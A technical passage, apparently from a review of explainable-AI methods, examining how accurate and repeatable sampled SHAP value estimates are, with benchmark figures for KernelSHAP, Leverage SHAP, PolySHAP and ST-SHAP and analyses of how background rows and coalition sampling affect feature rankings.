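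SHAP values can therefore be hard to approximate even when the rule is simple and the model's average output is easy to approximate. For the same formulas, efficient algorithms can estimate the share of inputs that the rule accepts to within a small relative error. But a SHAP value is an average of differences between such shares, and when two large shares differ only slightly, the errors in their estimates can exceed the difference. Decision trees are an exception, since Arenas and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that computes their exact SHAP values when the features are independent.

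Arenas and colleagues proved a similar result for rankings. Under widely believed assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always decide which of two features has the higher SHAP value, even for formulas without negation. Here too, sampling works quickly if the gap is wide. If two values differ by 0.1, estimates with errors below 0.05 put them in the right order. The problem is hard only when the gap, or the value itself, shrinks faster than any inverse power of the number of features. On a SHAP chart, the hardness results therefore concern near ties and bars close to zero, and a guarantee that covers the large bars can leave the order of the small ones undecided.

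### What the theorems take for granted

The theorems assume that the value function is fixed and that its values are known exactly. If the software uses the same 100 background rows for every coalition, the value function is fixed, but the estimates converge to the Shapley values defined by those rows rather than by the full population. If the model's outputs on the background data have a standard deviation of 0.2, the baseline $v(\emptyset)$ has a standard error of 0.02 as an estimate of its population value, and evaluating more coalitions does not reduce this error.

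If the software draws fresh rows for each coalition instead, $v(S)$ becomes noisy. Independent noise with mean zero averages out over many draws, so the estimates still converge, but more slowly. Musco and Witter added random noise to each coalition value. At the highest noise levels, most of the error came from the noise, and most of the difference between Leverage SHAP and the SHAP library's KernelSHAP disappeared. On the four-feature Iris data, the budget covered every coalition, so the noise was the only source of error.

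Finite variance is a weak requirement for a fixed game, because there are finitely many coalitions and the variance is finite whenever all their values are. The requirement can fail if the user explains log-odds and the model assigns some hybrid input a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the log-odds infinite. Even when finite, log-odds have no natural range, so the user must supply one before Hoeffding's bound can give a sampling budget.

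A sample can also show zero variance when the true variance is finite and positive. If a feature contributes 10 in one order out of a thousand and nothing otherwise, its Shapley value is 0.01. A sample of 100 orders misses that contribution about nine times out of ten. The sample variance is then zero, so error bars computed from it have zero width. The central limit theorem still holds for this feature, but 100 orders are too few for it to be useful.

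The regression results also assume that the sample has full rank. Without it, neither the normal approximation nor the guarantee that pairing is exact for two-way interactions applies. The rank depends only on which coalitions the software has drawn, so it is easy to check without further model evaluations.

The theorems cover only plain least squares. Covert and Lee mention that KernelSHAP in the SHAP library also allows a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which can set some to exactly zero. This shortens charts and may stabilise the fit when few coalitions are sampled, but it changes what the estimates converge to. Suppose a penalty removes feature 3 from the game $10z_1z_2 + 2z_3$ and the software refits the other two under the sum constraint. The two remaining features are interchangeable, so even with all coalitions in the regression, the result is (6, 6, 0) instead of the Shapley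 values (5, 5, 2).

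## Tests against exactly known Shapley values

The theorems show how fast sampling error shrinks, but its size depends on constants that differ from model to model. Researchers can measure the error when they have exact Shapley values for comparison. On boosted trees with 8 to 101 features, the SHAP library's KernelSHAP, using ten coalitions per feature, has a typical error of 5 to 13 per cent of the magnitude of the attribution vector, which contains all the Shapley values for one prediction. Some newer estimators are far more accurate. But exact values are available only for tree ensembles, a few simple functions and models with few features, so the tests mostly leave out the models for which sampling is the only option.

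### Where exact values come from

With few features, a program can compute exact Shapley values by evaluating every coalition. In the PolySHAP experiments, Fumagalli and colleagues did this for DistilBERT, a small language model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and for a vision transformer that classifies images. They kept the number of features low by using review excerpts of 14 tokens and dividing images into a 4 × 4 grid of patches. Sixteen patches have 65,536 coalitions, so exact values for 30 images take about two million model calls with a single fixed baseline for the absent patches. Averaging over 100 background rows would raise the total to 200 million.

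For larger inputs, nearly all benchmarks use ensembles of decision trees, because TreeSHAP can compute their Shapley values without visiting every coalition. The reason is easiest to see with one background row. Take the path from the root of a tree to one leaf. Let $A$ be the set of features whose splits on this path only the explained input satisfies, and $B$ the set whose splits only the background row satisfies. A hybrid input ends up in this leaf exactly when all of $A$ is present and all of $B$ is absent. (If neither row satisfies some split, no hybrid input gets there.) A leaf with output $c$ therefore contributes

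$$c\,\frac{(|A|-1)!\,|B|!}{(|A|+|B|)!} \;\text{ to each feature in } A, \qquad -c\,\frac{|A|!\,(|B|-1)!}{(|A|+|B|)!} \;\text{ to each feature in } B.$$

The first fraction is the share of orders in which the feature comes after the rest of $A$ and before all of $B$. Summing over leaves and trees and averaging over background rows gives the exact values. The game $12z_1z_2z_3$ corresponds to a single leaf with $c = 12$, three features in $A$ and none in $B$, so each feature gets $12 \cdot 2!/3! = 4$, which is the correct value.

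The comparison is fair only if TreeSHAP and the sampler use the same value function. Musco and Witter's experiment on the Iris data checks this, because their budget covered all 16 coalitions. The median squared error relative to TreeSHAP's values was about $2 \times 10^{-13}$, which is rounding error.

The Shapley values of a few simple functions can be calculated by hand. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, feature $i$ has the Shapley value $w_i(x_i - \bar x_i)$, where $\bar x_i$ is its background mean. A product term $c\prod_{i\in T} z_i$ adds $c/|T|$ to the value of each feature in $T$. Such functions are useful for finding programming errors, but many are poor tests of sampling. KernelSHAP is exact for linear models, and paired sampling is exact for two-way products, so a test function needs an interaction of at least three features to measure the error that remains after pairing.

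If no exact method is available, a very long sampling run can stand in for the exact answer. Covert and Lee did this in 2021 in the census-income comparison behind their advice to prefer the original KernelSHAP, using enough samples for their "true" values to pass their own convergence criterion. Using sampled reference values limits how small an effect the comparison can detect. In their results, the unbiased version appears to have the larger bias, although its bias is provably zero, and they attribute this to estimation error. Even without any bias, the average of 250 runs has an expected squared distance from the truth of 1/250 of a single run's variance, and any error in the reference values adds to it.

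### Errors at ten coalitions per feature

The most detailed published figures come from Musco and Witter, who trained XGBoost models (100 boosted trees with a maximum depth of 4) on eight datasets from the SHAP library. They tested budgets of 5 to 160 coalitions per feature, with 100 runs per setting, each explaining a randomly chosen prediction. Their main measure is the relative squared error, $\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2/\|\phi\|^2$. On Communities, a dataset about crime in US communities, the median error at ten coalitions per feature is 0.0876 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.0161 for the SHAP library's version and 0.00916 for Leverage SHAP.

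These numbers are squares, which makes the errors look smaller than they are. Their square roots are the length of the error vector relative to the vector of exact values, about 30, 13 and 10 per cent. The table gives the median errors for all datasets except Iris as square roots, at the same budget per feature.

| Dataset | Features | Plain KernelSHAP | SHAP library's KernelSHAP | SHAP library's permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP |
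|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 13.3% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Diabetes | 10 | 15.4% | 6.1% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| Adult | 12 | 20.3% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| Correlated | 60 | 20.1% | 9.2% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| Independent | 60 | 14.4% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| NHANES | 79 | 19.5% | 6.4% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Communities | 101 | 29.6% | 12.7% | 13.0% | 9.6% |

If an error of 13 per cent is spread evenly over the features, a SHAP value of average size is off by about 13 per cent. One a tenth of that size is off by more than its entire value and may well have the wrong sign.

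Pairing accounts for most of the gap between plain KernelSHAP and the other methods. Musco and Witter added only pairing to plain KernelSHAP and, with the same number of coalition values, cut the mean squared error by a factor of 4.5 to 7 on the four datasets with 60 or more features. If the large-sample formula already holds at this budget, the limit theorem's rule for pairing at an equal budget implies that the even part of the game caused about 8 to 13 times as much error as the odd part.

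The SHAP library's KernelSHAP also pairs coalitions, and it includes all coalitions of a given size when the budget allows. Oddly, including them all doesn't always help. On the California, Diabetes and Adult datasets, the library's version was less accurate than plain KernelSHAP with pairing. Its median error on California was 4.5 per cent, against 1.9 per cent for the plain version.

Permutation sampling had a lower median error than KernelSHAP, the library's other sampler, on six of the seven datasets in the table, but KernelSHAP had a lower mean error on five of the seven. Permutation sampling tends to be more accurate on a typical prediction but has larger errors on the difficult ones.

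Leverage SHAP had the lowest median error on all seven datasets. Musco and Witter report that it halves the error of the library's KernelSHAP on average, but they measure squared error, so the error vector is only about 29 per cent shorter. Their average also includes datasets with few features, where the gain was largest. On datasets with 60 or more features, Leverage SHAP's squared error averaged 65 per cent of KernelSHAP's, which makes the error vector about 20 per cent shorter. Since squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of coalitions sampled, KernelSHAP would need about one and a half times as many to match Leverage SHAP on these datasets.

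In their 2025 work on a unified framework, Chen and colleagues compared the same sampling distributions using deeper XGBoost trees, a single prediction per dataset, 100 random seeds and up to 32,768 coalitions. The distributions performed comparably, with leverage sampling somewhat ahead of KernelSHAP's. The choice between regression and the unbiased formula mattered more, and regression was usually better. Reweighting gives improvements of a similar size. In *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, Olsen and Jullum (2025) replaced KernelSHAP's random weights with deterministic ones, which reduced the number of coalitions needed for the same accuracy by 5 to 50 per cent.

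### Features, budget and interactions

With a fixed number of coalitions per feature, the error does not rise steadily with the number of features. All four methods in the table were more accurate on NHANES, with 79 features, than on Correlated, with 60. The errors on the small datasets are low partly because the budget covers a large share of the possible coalitions. It covers almost a third of them for California (80 of 256) but a negligible fraction for NHANES (790 of 2^79).

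Plain KernelSHAP had an error of 14 per cent on the Independent dataset, even though the dataset's target is linear. This happened because the explained model is a set of boosted trees, which approximates the linear function with steps and adds interactions that the target doesn't have. A model's Shapley values can therefore be hard to estimate even when the data follow a simple rule.

On the four large datasets, the squared error should fall in inverse proportion to the budget. Going from 10 to 160 coalitions per feature would then cut the error length to a quarter, from 12.7 to about 3.2 per cent for the library's KernelSHAP on Communities. One benchmark result is consistent with this rate. On NHANES, the squared error of Leverage SHAP stays between 69 and 75 per cent of the library's at every budget tested, as it should if both shrink equally fast. By the same rule, permutation sampling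 would have an error of roughly 9 per cent on Communities after the ten cycles that the library's older interface runs by default, which use about 20 coalitions per feature. On small datasets, the error eventually falls much faster. California has only 256 coalitions in total, so a budget of 40 per feature is enough to evaluate them all, and the sampling error disappears.

The PolySHAP experiments show how much of the error comes from interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues tested 15 models with 8 to 101 features, explaining 30 predictions per model with up to 20,000 coalitions. The tabular models were random forests of ten trees. With paired sampling and the same budget, adding all three-way terms to KernelSHAP reduced the median squared error about 290-fold on a housing dataset with 8 features, 70-fold on Adult and 1,900-fold on a real-estate dataset with 15 features. Three-way interactions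 must have caused nearly all the remaining error in these forests.

Of the two neural networks with comparable figures, DistilBERT had its median error fall only by a factor of 1.7, while a vision transformer with nine image patches had its error rise slightly. Extra terms make the regression harder to fit, since 14 features already require 469 coefficients. But this version of Adult also has 14 features, so the number of coefficients alone doesn't explain why the neural networks differed from it. Interactions among more than three features are a more likely reason.

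With 101 features there are 166,650 three-way terms, far too many for a budget of 20,000. OddSHAP, the method from the odd-estimator work, fits boosted trees to the sampled coalition values, uses them to find the strongest odd interactions, and includes only those in the regression. Fumagalli and colleagues compared it with ten other methods at roughly 100 coalitions per feature. They measured mean squared error in the units of each model's output, so errors can be compared only within a dataset. The table therefore shows Leverage SHAP's error as a multiple of the best method's error.

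| Dataset | Features | Coalitions | Most accurate method | Leverage SHAP's squared error, as a multiple of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 1,440 | RegressionMSR | 2.5 |
| Real estate | 15 | 1,722 | PolySHAP with three-way terms | 1,100 |
| Vision transformer | 16 | 1,705 | RegressionMSR | 3.5 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2,281 | Fractional factorial design | 50 |
| Independent | 60 | 5,521 | OddSHAP | 16 |
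| Correlated | 60 | 5,521 | OddSHAP | 4.0 |
| NHANES | 79 | 5,864 | OddSHAP | 11 |
| Communities | 101 | 11,126 | OddSHAP | 5.8 |

RegressionMSR fits boosted trees to the sampled values and then corrects the result for the trees' residuals. Without that correction, the error was more than nine times as large on both DistilBERT and Communities. The method has an advantage when the explained model is made of trees, but it also did best on the two neural networks. On breast cancer, however, its squared error was about nine times that of Leverage SHAP.

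The fractional factorial design, which ignores interactions of five or more features, did far worse on the neural networks than on the breast-cancer trees. Its squared error was about 20 times that of Leverage SHAP on DistilBERT and about 15 times on the vision transformer. An analyst who chose an estimator from the tree results alone could pick one of the worst for a neural network.

OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5 out of 11, but it needs a budget of more than ten coalitions per feature to fit any interactions. Below that, it returns the Shapley values of its boosted trees. With 10,000 coalitions, a regression with about 1,000 terms had at most a sixth of Leverage SHAP's squared error on every dataset in the comparison, and 1/62 of it on breast cancer. With many more terms, the regression overfitted and its error rose again.

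The unbiased version of KernelSHAP did badly, as the theory predicts, with a squared error on Communities 48 times that of Leverage SHAP. Permutation sampling also trailed Leverage SHAP by much more than in Musco and Witter's tests. On NHANES its squared error was more than five times as large, while Musco and Witter's medians differ by a factor of only 1.2. The two studies used different models, budgets and implementations, so neither ratio is a safe prediction for a new model.

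None of these tests has exact values for a neural network with more than 16 features, so any estimate of sampling accuracy on a network with 50 or 100 features is an extrapolation. The tests do cover large tree models, but TreeSHAP makes sampling unnecessary for those in practice.

### Bad explanations behind a good average

A benchmark's median error can be a poor guide to the error of a single explanation, which is what a user wants to know. On Adult, permutation sampling had a median squared error of 0.00288, which corresponds to 5.4 per cent of the vector length. But the mean was 0.0132, more than twice the upper quartile of 0.00619. For the mean to be this high, the worst quarter of squared errors would have to average at least about 0.042, even if all the others were as large as the quartiles allow. That corresponds to an error of 21 per cent of the vector length, about four times the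 median error.

Leverage SHAP has a milder form of the same problem. On NHANES, its median error is 4.8 per cent, but the worst quarter of cases averages at least 11 per cent by the same calculation. The summary statistics don't show how many of these cases, if any, are predictions close to the baseline with small Shapley values, where a modest absolute error is large in relative terms.

The sources of the scatter also differ between studies. Musco and Witter explained a different prediction in each run, so their quartiles combine variation between predictions with sampling variation. Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate for a single prediction per dataset, so their spread comes from sampling alone but may not represent other predictions. Repeating the estimate many times for each of many predictions would separate the two sources of variation.

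### Whether the leading features are right

A low squared error does not guarantee that the most important features are ranked correctly. Suppose the exact values are (10, 1, 0) and the estimate is (10, 0, 1). The estimate has the correct total, and its relative squared error is only 0.02, close to the median for the library's KernelSHAP on Communities. But the third feature ranks second in the estimate, and the feature that should rank second has a value of 0.

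An error vector of length $e$ can reverse the order of two features only if their exact values differ by at most $\sqrt2\,e$. With Leverage SHAP's median error on Communities, this limit is 13.5 per cent of the length of the attribution vector. In a vector of 101 features, a feature of average size has a value of about 10 per cent of that length, so the error could still swap it with a feature that has no effect. The limit assumes the worst case, in which the whole error falls on the two features being compared. In practice the error is likely to be spread over many features, and most pairs 10 per cent apart will then be in the right order, but the squared error alone can't confirm this.

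A few benchmarks measure rankings directly. For PolySHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues also report Precision@5, the share of the estimated top five features that belong to the true top five. Small tabular models scored very well, while image models, language models and models with 60 or more features needed larger budgets for similar results. Scores are hard to compare between models with different numbers of features, because random guessing would score 56 per cent on average with nine features and 5 per cent with 101. Precision@5 is also unaffected by the order within the top five.

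Modelling interactions improved Precision@5 less clearly than squared error, which the authors attribute to the regression not optimising for rank. On Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of all features, PolySHAP without pairing did clearly worse than other methods for models with 60 or more features, despite its good Precision@5 scores. The authors suspect that the difference comes mainly from features with small Shapley values.

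That is plausible, because the Spearman correlation gives every feature equal weight. With 101 features, swapping the first and second leaves the correlation at 0.99999, and even swapping the first and tenth leaves it at 0.999. Most users want to know what mattered most, and an explanation can get this wrong even when the correlation is high. The correlation may also be low only because features that hardly matter have changed places.

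Image experiments by Chen and colleagues show how large a budget a complete ranking can take. They trained tree models on MNIST (handwritten digits, 64 features) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, 3,072 features). For ten test images from each, they compared estimates from 500 to 100,000 coalitions with exact values. Their regression estimators were more accurate than the SHAP library's KernelSHAP on both datasets, but slower than estimators based on the unbiased formula. On MNIST, the estimated ranking matched the exact one at 100,000 coalitions, or over 1,500 per feature, more than 150 times the budget in the first table.

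On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation with the exact Shapley values rose substantially with the budget, but Chen and colleagues do not report a match. With this many features, 100,000 coalitions is only about 33 per feature. At the lower end, 500 coalitions are too few to determine the regression's 3,071 free coefficients, so part of the ranking is arbitrary.

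## Repeated explanations of the same prediction

A rerun test compares two explanations of the same prediction, keeping the trained model and the input fixed and changing only the explainer's random seed. It doesn't need exact Shapley values, which nobody can compute for a typical neural network with 50 features, so it works for any model.

Tests that explain the same prediction repeatedly often find large disagreements. In one test of a credit-scoring network, two explanations of the same prediction had different top features 43 per cent of the time. The network has only ten features and each run evaluated every coalition of them, so the disagreement came entirely from the background rows, which changed from run to run.

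### Three measures of disagreement

The *Euclidean distance* between two explanations is the length of the vector of differences, $\|\phi-\phi'\|$. Benchmarks also use it to measure how far an explanation is from the exact values.

The *top-k Jaccard distance* compares only the sets $T$ and $T'$ of the $k$ features with the largest absolute SHAP values:

$$1-\frac{|T\cap T'|}{|T\cup T'|}$$

For $k=3$, the Jaccard distance between the top features of two runs is 0 if both runs select the same three features, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three differ. The order within the top three does not affect the distance.

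*Rank-biased overlap* (RBO) compares the full rankings but gives more weight to the top. Let $o_\ell$ be the fraction of the top $\ell$ features that the two rankings share. RBO is a weighted average of $o_1, o_2, \dots$ in which each weight is $p<1$ times the previous one, and $1-\text{RBO}$ is the distance.

Here are two possible explanations of the same prediction:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Feature 6 |
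|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| Run 2 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.052 |

The Euclidean distance is 0.008, or about 7 per cent of the length of either vector, which would be an acceptable error in the benchmarks. But the two sets of top three features don't overlap, so the Jaccard distance is 1. The RBO distance with $p=5/6$ is only 0.49, even though the ranking is completely reversed, because any two rankings of the same six features overlap completely once all six are compared.

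SHAP values can also change between runs while their ranking stays the same. If one run gives (0.30, 0.05, 0.01) and another gives (0.20, 0.12, 0.04), the total and the ranking are unchanged, but the leading feature's value is a third lower in the second run.

The right measure depends on how people use the explanation. All six features in the table are nearly tied, and a data scientist looking at the bars would see that. But a rejected loan applicant who receives only the top three reasons would get completely different reasons from each of the two runs.

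### How often the leading features change

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these tests in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They used four tabular datasets: German Credit (16 features), Diabetes (8), ACS Income (8) and Give Me Some Credit (10), which is used to predict whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments. On each dataset, they trained decision trees, random forests, XGBoost models and two kinds of neural network (multilayer perceptrons and FT-Transformers, which are designed for tabular data).

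The experiments varied the training seed and the explainer seed separately. Retraining the model usually caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, and rerunning the explainer caused more on the two large ones. All the results below are for a fixed model. The explainer ran five times per prediction, each time with a new background sample of 100 rows, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare.

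The table shows how often the leading feature changed when KernelSHAP explained the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn background rows.

| Dataset | Predictions | Two runs disagree on the leading feature | Five runs do not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The pairwise rate is better for comparing studies because the last column would rise with more runs. Compress Then Explain, a method that selects background rows that represent the whole dataset more closely, lowered the pairwise rate on Give Me Some Credit to 32.0 per cent. It raised the rate slightly on the other two datasets.

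On the small datasets, the set of top three features changed more often than the leading feature. Again for the FT-Transformer, the set differed in 28 per cent of comparisons on German Credit, 30 per cent on Diabetes, 24 per cent on ACS Income and 49 per cent on Give Me Some Credit.

Hwang and colleagues compared the distances with chance baselines. For Jaccard distance and RBO, the baseline is the average distance between two slightly scrambled copies of one ranking. For Euclidean distance, it is the typical distance between two independent random divisions of a total attribution of 0.4 among the features. They repeated this calculation for a range of settings and used the lowest baseline as the threshold. With 100 background rows, they found what they call an illusion of stability. The share of comparisons above the Euclidean threshold rounded to zero for every dataset and model, but the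 top-three distance exceeded its threshold in up to half of the comparisons.

Rankings can change while distances stay small, but the top-three threshold is also stricter than the Euclidean one. For ten features, the Euclidean threshold is about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations based on 100 random rows were on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from explanations based on the whole training set, so the typical error could grow more than tenfold without crossing the threshold. The top-three threshold is below 0.5, the smallest possible distance between two different sets, so any change in the set counts. The 49 per cent figure therefore means that about half the pairs had at least one different feature in the top three. Two sets of three features drawn at random from ten would differ 99 per cent of the time.

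The figures for the leading feature don't depend on any baseline, which makes them easier to interpret.

### Confident predictions

Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of confident predictions, with a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, with explanations of borderline ones, with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations of the borderline predictions were generally less stable, but those of the confident predictions were often unstable too. On Give Me Some Credit, ranking distances were larger for the confident predictions with several types of model.

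A possible reason is that many confident predictions on this dataset are close to the baseline. Only 6.7 per cent of the borrowers fell seriously behind, so a predicted risk of 5 per cent counts as confident but leaves little for SHAP to divide among the features. Small SHAP values tend to have small gaps between them, so a small error can change their order. Hwang and colleagues suggested small gaps as an explanation but did not test it directly.

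The FT-Transformer gave one applicant in the German Credit dataset a 94 per cent probability of being a bad risk. Savings, checking account status, loan amount and credit history each reached the top three in three of the five runs, and no feature did so more often. The number of existing credits had a median SHAP value of 0.004, but in one run it reached 0.084, close to the highest value of any feature in any run. This applicant is an extreme example. For the median applicant in the dataset, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

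### Coalitions or background rows

Two runs can differ because they sampled different coalitions or because they used different background rows. Hwang and colleagues gave KernelSHAP a budget of 256 coalitions ($2^8$) for Diabetes and ACS Income, and 1,024 ($2^{10}$) for Give Me Some Credit. These budgets covered every possible coalition, as their appendix confirms, so each run returned the exact Shapley values for its own 100 background rows, and runs could differ only because of those rows. German Credit was the only dataset where the runs also sampled coalitions, with a budget of 1,024 out of 65,536 possible coalitions.

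The background rows affect a SHAP value through a simple average. Let $\phi_i(z)$ be the Shapley value of feature $i$ when a single background row $z$ supplies all the absent values. The value function averages over the rows, and Shapley values are linear in the value function, so with $K$ rows

$$\phi_i = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i(z_k).$$

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, write SHAP estimates in this form and show that they are approximately normal when the sample of rows is large. Suppose the rows come at random from a large population, and permutation sampling then uses $n$ independent feature orders. The variance of the estimate around the population's SHAP value is

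$$\frac{s_i^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n},$$

where $s_i^2$ is the variance of $\phi_i(z)$ from row to row and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the marginal contributions for a given background, averaged over backgrounds. More orders shrink only the second term. Even evaluating every coalition leaves $s_i^2/K$.

Suppose a linear credit score rises by 0.5 points per £1,000 of income, and incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000. With one background row, the SHAP value of income has a standard deviation of 10 points across repeated explanations. This falls to 1 point with 100 rows and 0.25 points with 1,600. KernelSHAP is exact for linear models, so this error comes entirely from the choice of background rows.

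A background dataset of 100 rows is a common choice. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, note that the SHAP documentation suggests this number. According to Laberge and colleagues, some of SHAP's explainers cut larger background datasets to 100 randomly chosen rows. A user who passes in the full training set may therefore get a small random sample without asking for one.

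Hwang and colleagues also varied the number of background rows, and the results fit the formula. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of FT-Transformer comparisons with different top-three sets fell from 49 per cent with 100 rows to 19 per cent with 1,600. On Diabetes, the share fell to zero when the background included all 313 training rows, because nothing random remained. On German Credit, however, about 9 to 13 per cent of comparisons for the two neural networks still had different top-three sets when the background included all 790 training rows. The background was the same in every run, so these differences must come from sampling coalitions.

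On the three datasets without coalition sampling, averaging five runs gives exactly the same SHAP values as a single run with all 500 background rows. Reporting the average therefore makes use of every rerun, and the user can estimate a standard error from the spread between runs.

Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of the background data in a different way. They trained a small neural network to predict deaths in intensive care and explained it with DeepExplainer, a SHAP method for neural networks that does not sample coalitions. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 different backgrounds and used each one to explain the predictions for the same 13,476 hospital admissions. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the SHAP values, summed over all 21 variables, about 13-fold, compared with the tenfold reduction the formula predicts.

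They also ranked the variables by total absolute SHAP value over all admissions. These global rankings still changed with the background. To measure this, they split each ranking into quarters and calculated the Jaccard similarity between corresponding quarters of two rankings. The average similarity rose from 0.87 with 100 background rows to 0.92 with 1,000. The exact order of the variables was less stable than which quarter each variable fell in, and the middle of the ranking was less stable than the top and bottom.

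Averaging over 13,476 admissions did not remove the instability. All the admissions in a run share the same background rows, so an unusual background can push many of their SHAP values in the same direction. Explaining more admissions does not average out this shared error.

Switching to the conditional definition of SHAP does not remove the randomness either, because the values for the absent features are drawn at random. When Hwang and colleagues tested this version on Diabetes, two runs disagreed on the leading feature in 5 to 6 per cent of comparisons, against 7 to 9 per cent for the usual version in the same experiment. The two versions used different sampling settings, so the comparison doesn't show that conditioning itself made the explanations more stable.

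### A test with 278 features

Hwang and colleagues also tested the Arrhythmia dataset, which has 278 features derived from patient records and heart measurements. For each of two neural networks, they explained 84 predictions five times each, using 100 background rows and 1,024 coalitions, which is fewer than four coalitions per feature. The software kept only ten features with nonzero values in each explanation.

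Two runs gave different leading features in 34 to 38 per cent of comparisons and different sets of top three features in 78 to 84 per cent. On average, only about five of the ten selected features were the same in both runs.

This test most resembles ordinary use of KernelSHAP on a wide dataset, but its results are hard to attribute to one cause. The runs differed in both their coalitions and their background rows, and because only ten features are selected, a small change in a feature's SHAP value can remove it from the explanation entirely. Repeating the test with fixed background rows and new coalitions, and then with fixed coalitions and new background rows, would separate the first two causes.

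### When global rankings are stable

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) report much more reassuring results in *φ-Table*. They trained random forests on seven regression datasets and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. Rankings from only 50 explained rows agreed closely with reference rankings from up to 600. The top five features overlapped by 92 to 100 per cent on average, and rank correlations averaged 0.96 or more.

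This is consistent with the rerun studies, because Kim and colleagues varied the number of predictions they explained, while Hwang and colleagues varied the background rows for a single prediction. SHAP values for random forests can also be computed exactly, without sampling coalitions. The result shows that 50 predictions can be enough to find a model's most important features overall, if each prediction's SHAP values are accurate. It provides little evidence about whether the explanation of one prediction is stable.

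Two of the seven datasets inflate the agreement. They have only four and five usable features, so the top five always overlap completely. On some of the others, the leading features differ widely in importance. In an example for California Housing, median income has a SHAP importance of 0.53 and the next feature 0.19, so even a fairly large error would leave median income first.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measure stability by rerunning the explainer many times on the same prediction, estimating the distribution of each feature's value, and counting how many of the top features have distributions that barely overlap. If the values are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, their default threshold requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations between two features' means. If the errors are also independent,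 a single run would put the two features in the wrong order about 3 per cent of the time.

Conti and colleagues took 50 predictions from each of four datasets and explained each prediction 50 times. For two of the datasets, Churn and Diabetes, the SHAP values were practically identical in every run. Hwang and colleagues found unstable rankings on the same Diabetes data, although for different models. The results most likely differ because Conti and colleagues used a fixed background dataset and a large coalition budget, which left almost nothing to vary between runs.

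### Making KernelSHAP repeatable

With a fixed background, any remaining differences between KernelSHAP runs come from the coalitions. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, studied this case on eight datasets with 12 to 57 features. They explained ten predictions per dataset 20 times each and limited every explanation to four features with nonzero values. For one prediction from the Dry Bean dataset, which has 16 features, three runs with identical settings did not select the same four. Over 20 runs with a budget of 200 coalitions, they report a Jaccard similarity of 0.74, where 1 means complete agreement. (Their formula divides the number of features common to all runs by the number that appear in any run. With four features per run, this cannot give 0.74, so the figure may be an average over pairs.)

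They traced the instability to the order in which the SHAP library chooses coalitions. The library starts with the coalitions that have one feature present or one absent, which they call layer 1. It then moves to layer 2, with two present or two absent, and so on. Eventually it stops filling whole layers and samples from all the remaining ones. For 15 features and a budget of 1,200, it fills the first two layers with 240 coalitions and draws the other 960 at random from layers 3 to 7.

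Their alternative, ST-SHAP, keeps filling layers as long as the budget allows. In this example, it includes all 910 coalitions of layer 3 and draws only the last 50 at random, from layer 4. If the budget runs out exactly at the end of a layer, the method makes no random choices, so it gives the same result every time. In their tests, ST-SHAP was generally more stable than KernelSHAP, and perfectly stable with complete layers.

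Kelodjou and colleagues also checked whether the fitted linear function matched the model's outputs, and found that ST-SHAP did about as well as KernelSHAP. But they measured the match on the same coalitions used for the fit, and a wrong estimate can fit those perfectly, as (0, 0, 12) did for the game $10z_1z_2 + 2z_3$. The measured match tended to get worse as the budget grew, because the middle layers are harder to fit.

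### Stable and wrong

Reruns can show that estimates are inaccurate. If two runs estimate the same exact values and their results are a distance $D$ apart, at least one of them has an error of $D/2$ or more. For independent, unbiased runs, the mean squared distance between two results is twice the mean squared error of one, so reruns can also be used to estimate the typical error. A small distance between two results doesn't show that they are accurate, because both runs can have the same error.

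Fixing the random seed is the simplest way to get perfect agreement between runs. It is good practice because it lets others reproduce a result, but it does not change the sampling error. Runs with independent seeds can also agree on a wrong value. If a feature contributes only in one order out of a thousand, as in the earlier example, five independent runs of 100 orders each would all give it a value of exactly zero about 61 per cent of the time.

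ST-SHAP with only layer 1 makes the same error in every run. Suppose the game $12z_1z_2z_3$ has a fourth feature with no effect. The exact Shapley values are (4, 4, 4, 0). For layer 1, Kelodjou and colleagues derive a formula that averages a feature's effect when it joins the empty coalition and its effect when it joins last. This gives (6, 6, 6, 0), which adds up to 18 instead of 12. To correct the total, the formula then subtracts 1.5 from every value, which gives (4.5, 4.5, 4.5, −1.5), so the feature that the model ignores receives a negative SHAP value.

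This error varies widely on real data. Kelodjou and colleagues compared the layer-1 values with exact SHAP values using $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the values are no better than giving every feature the same share. On the Boston housing data, the average $R^2$ was at least 0.98 for all three types of model. For a random forest on the Credit Card data, the average over ten predictions was 0.02, even though the layer-1 values were just as repeatable as on the Boston data.

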